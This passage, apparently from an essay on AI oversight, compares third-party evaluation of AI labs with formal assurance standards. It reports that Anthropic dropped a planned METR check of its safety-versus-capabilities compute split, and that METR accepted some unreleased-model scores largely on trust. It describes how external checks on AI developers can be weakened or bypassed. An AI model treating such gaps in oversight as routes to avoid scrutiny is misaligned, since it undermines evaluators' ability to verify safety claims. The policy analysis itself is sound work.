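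However, direct evaluation has weaker protection against interference. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a provider following ISSA 5000 could not have agreed to such a change without a reasonable justification, and METR had no equivalent rule to cite. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

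The two kinds of work would complement each other. In its November assessment, METR had to accept Anthropic's scores for unreleased models largely on trust, although it had tested an early version of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a separate evaluation. If an assurance provider had already checked the scores, the list of models, the headcount and the computing records, METR could have spent its eleven weeks on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which assurance can't establish.
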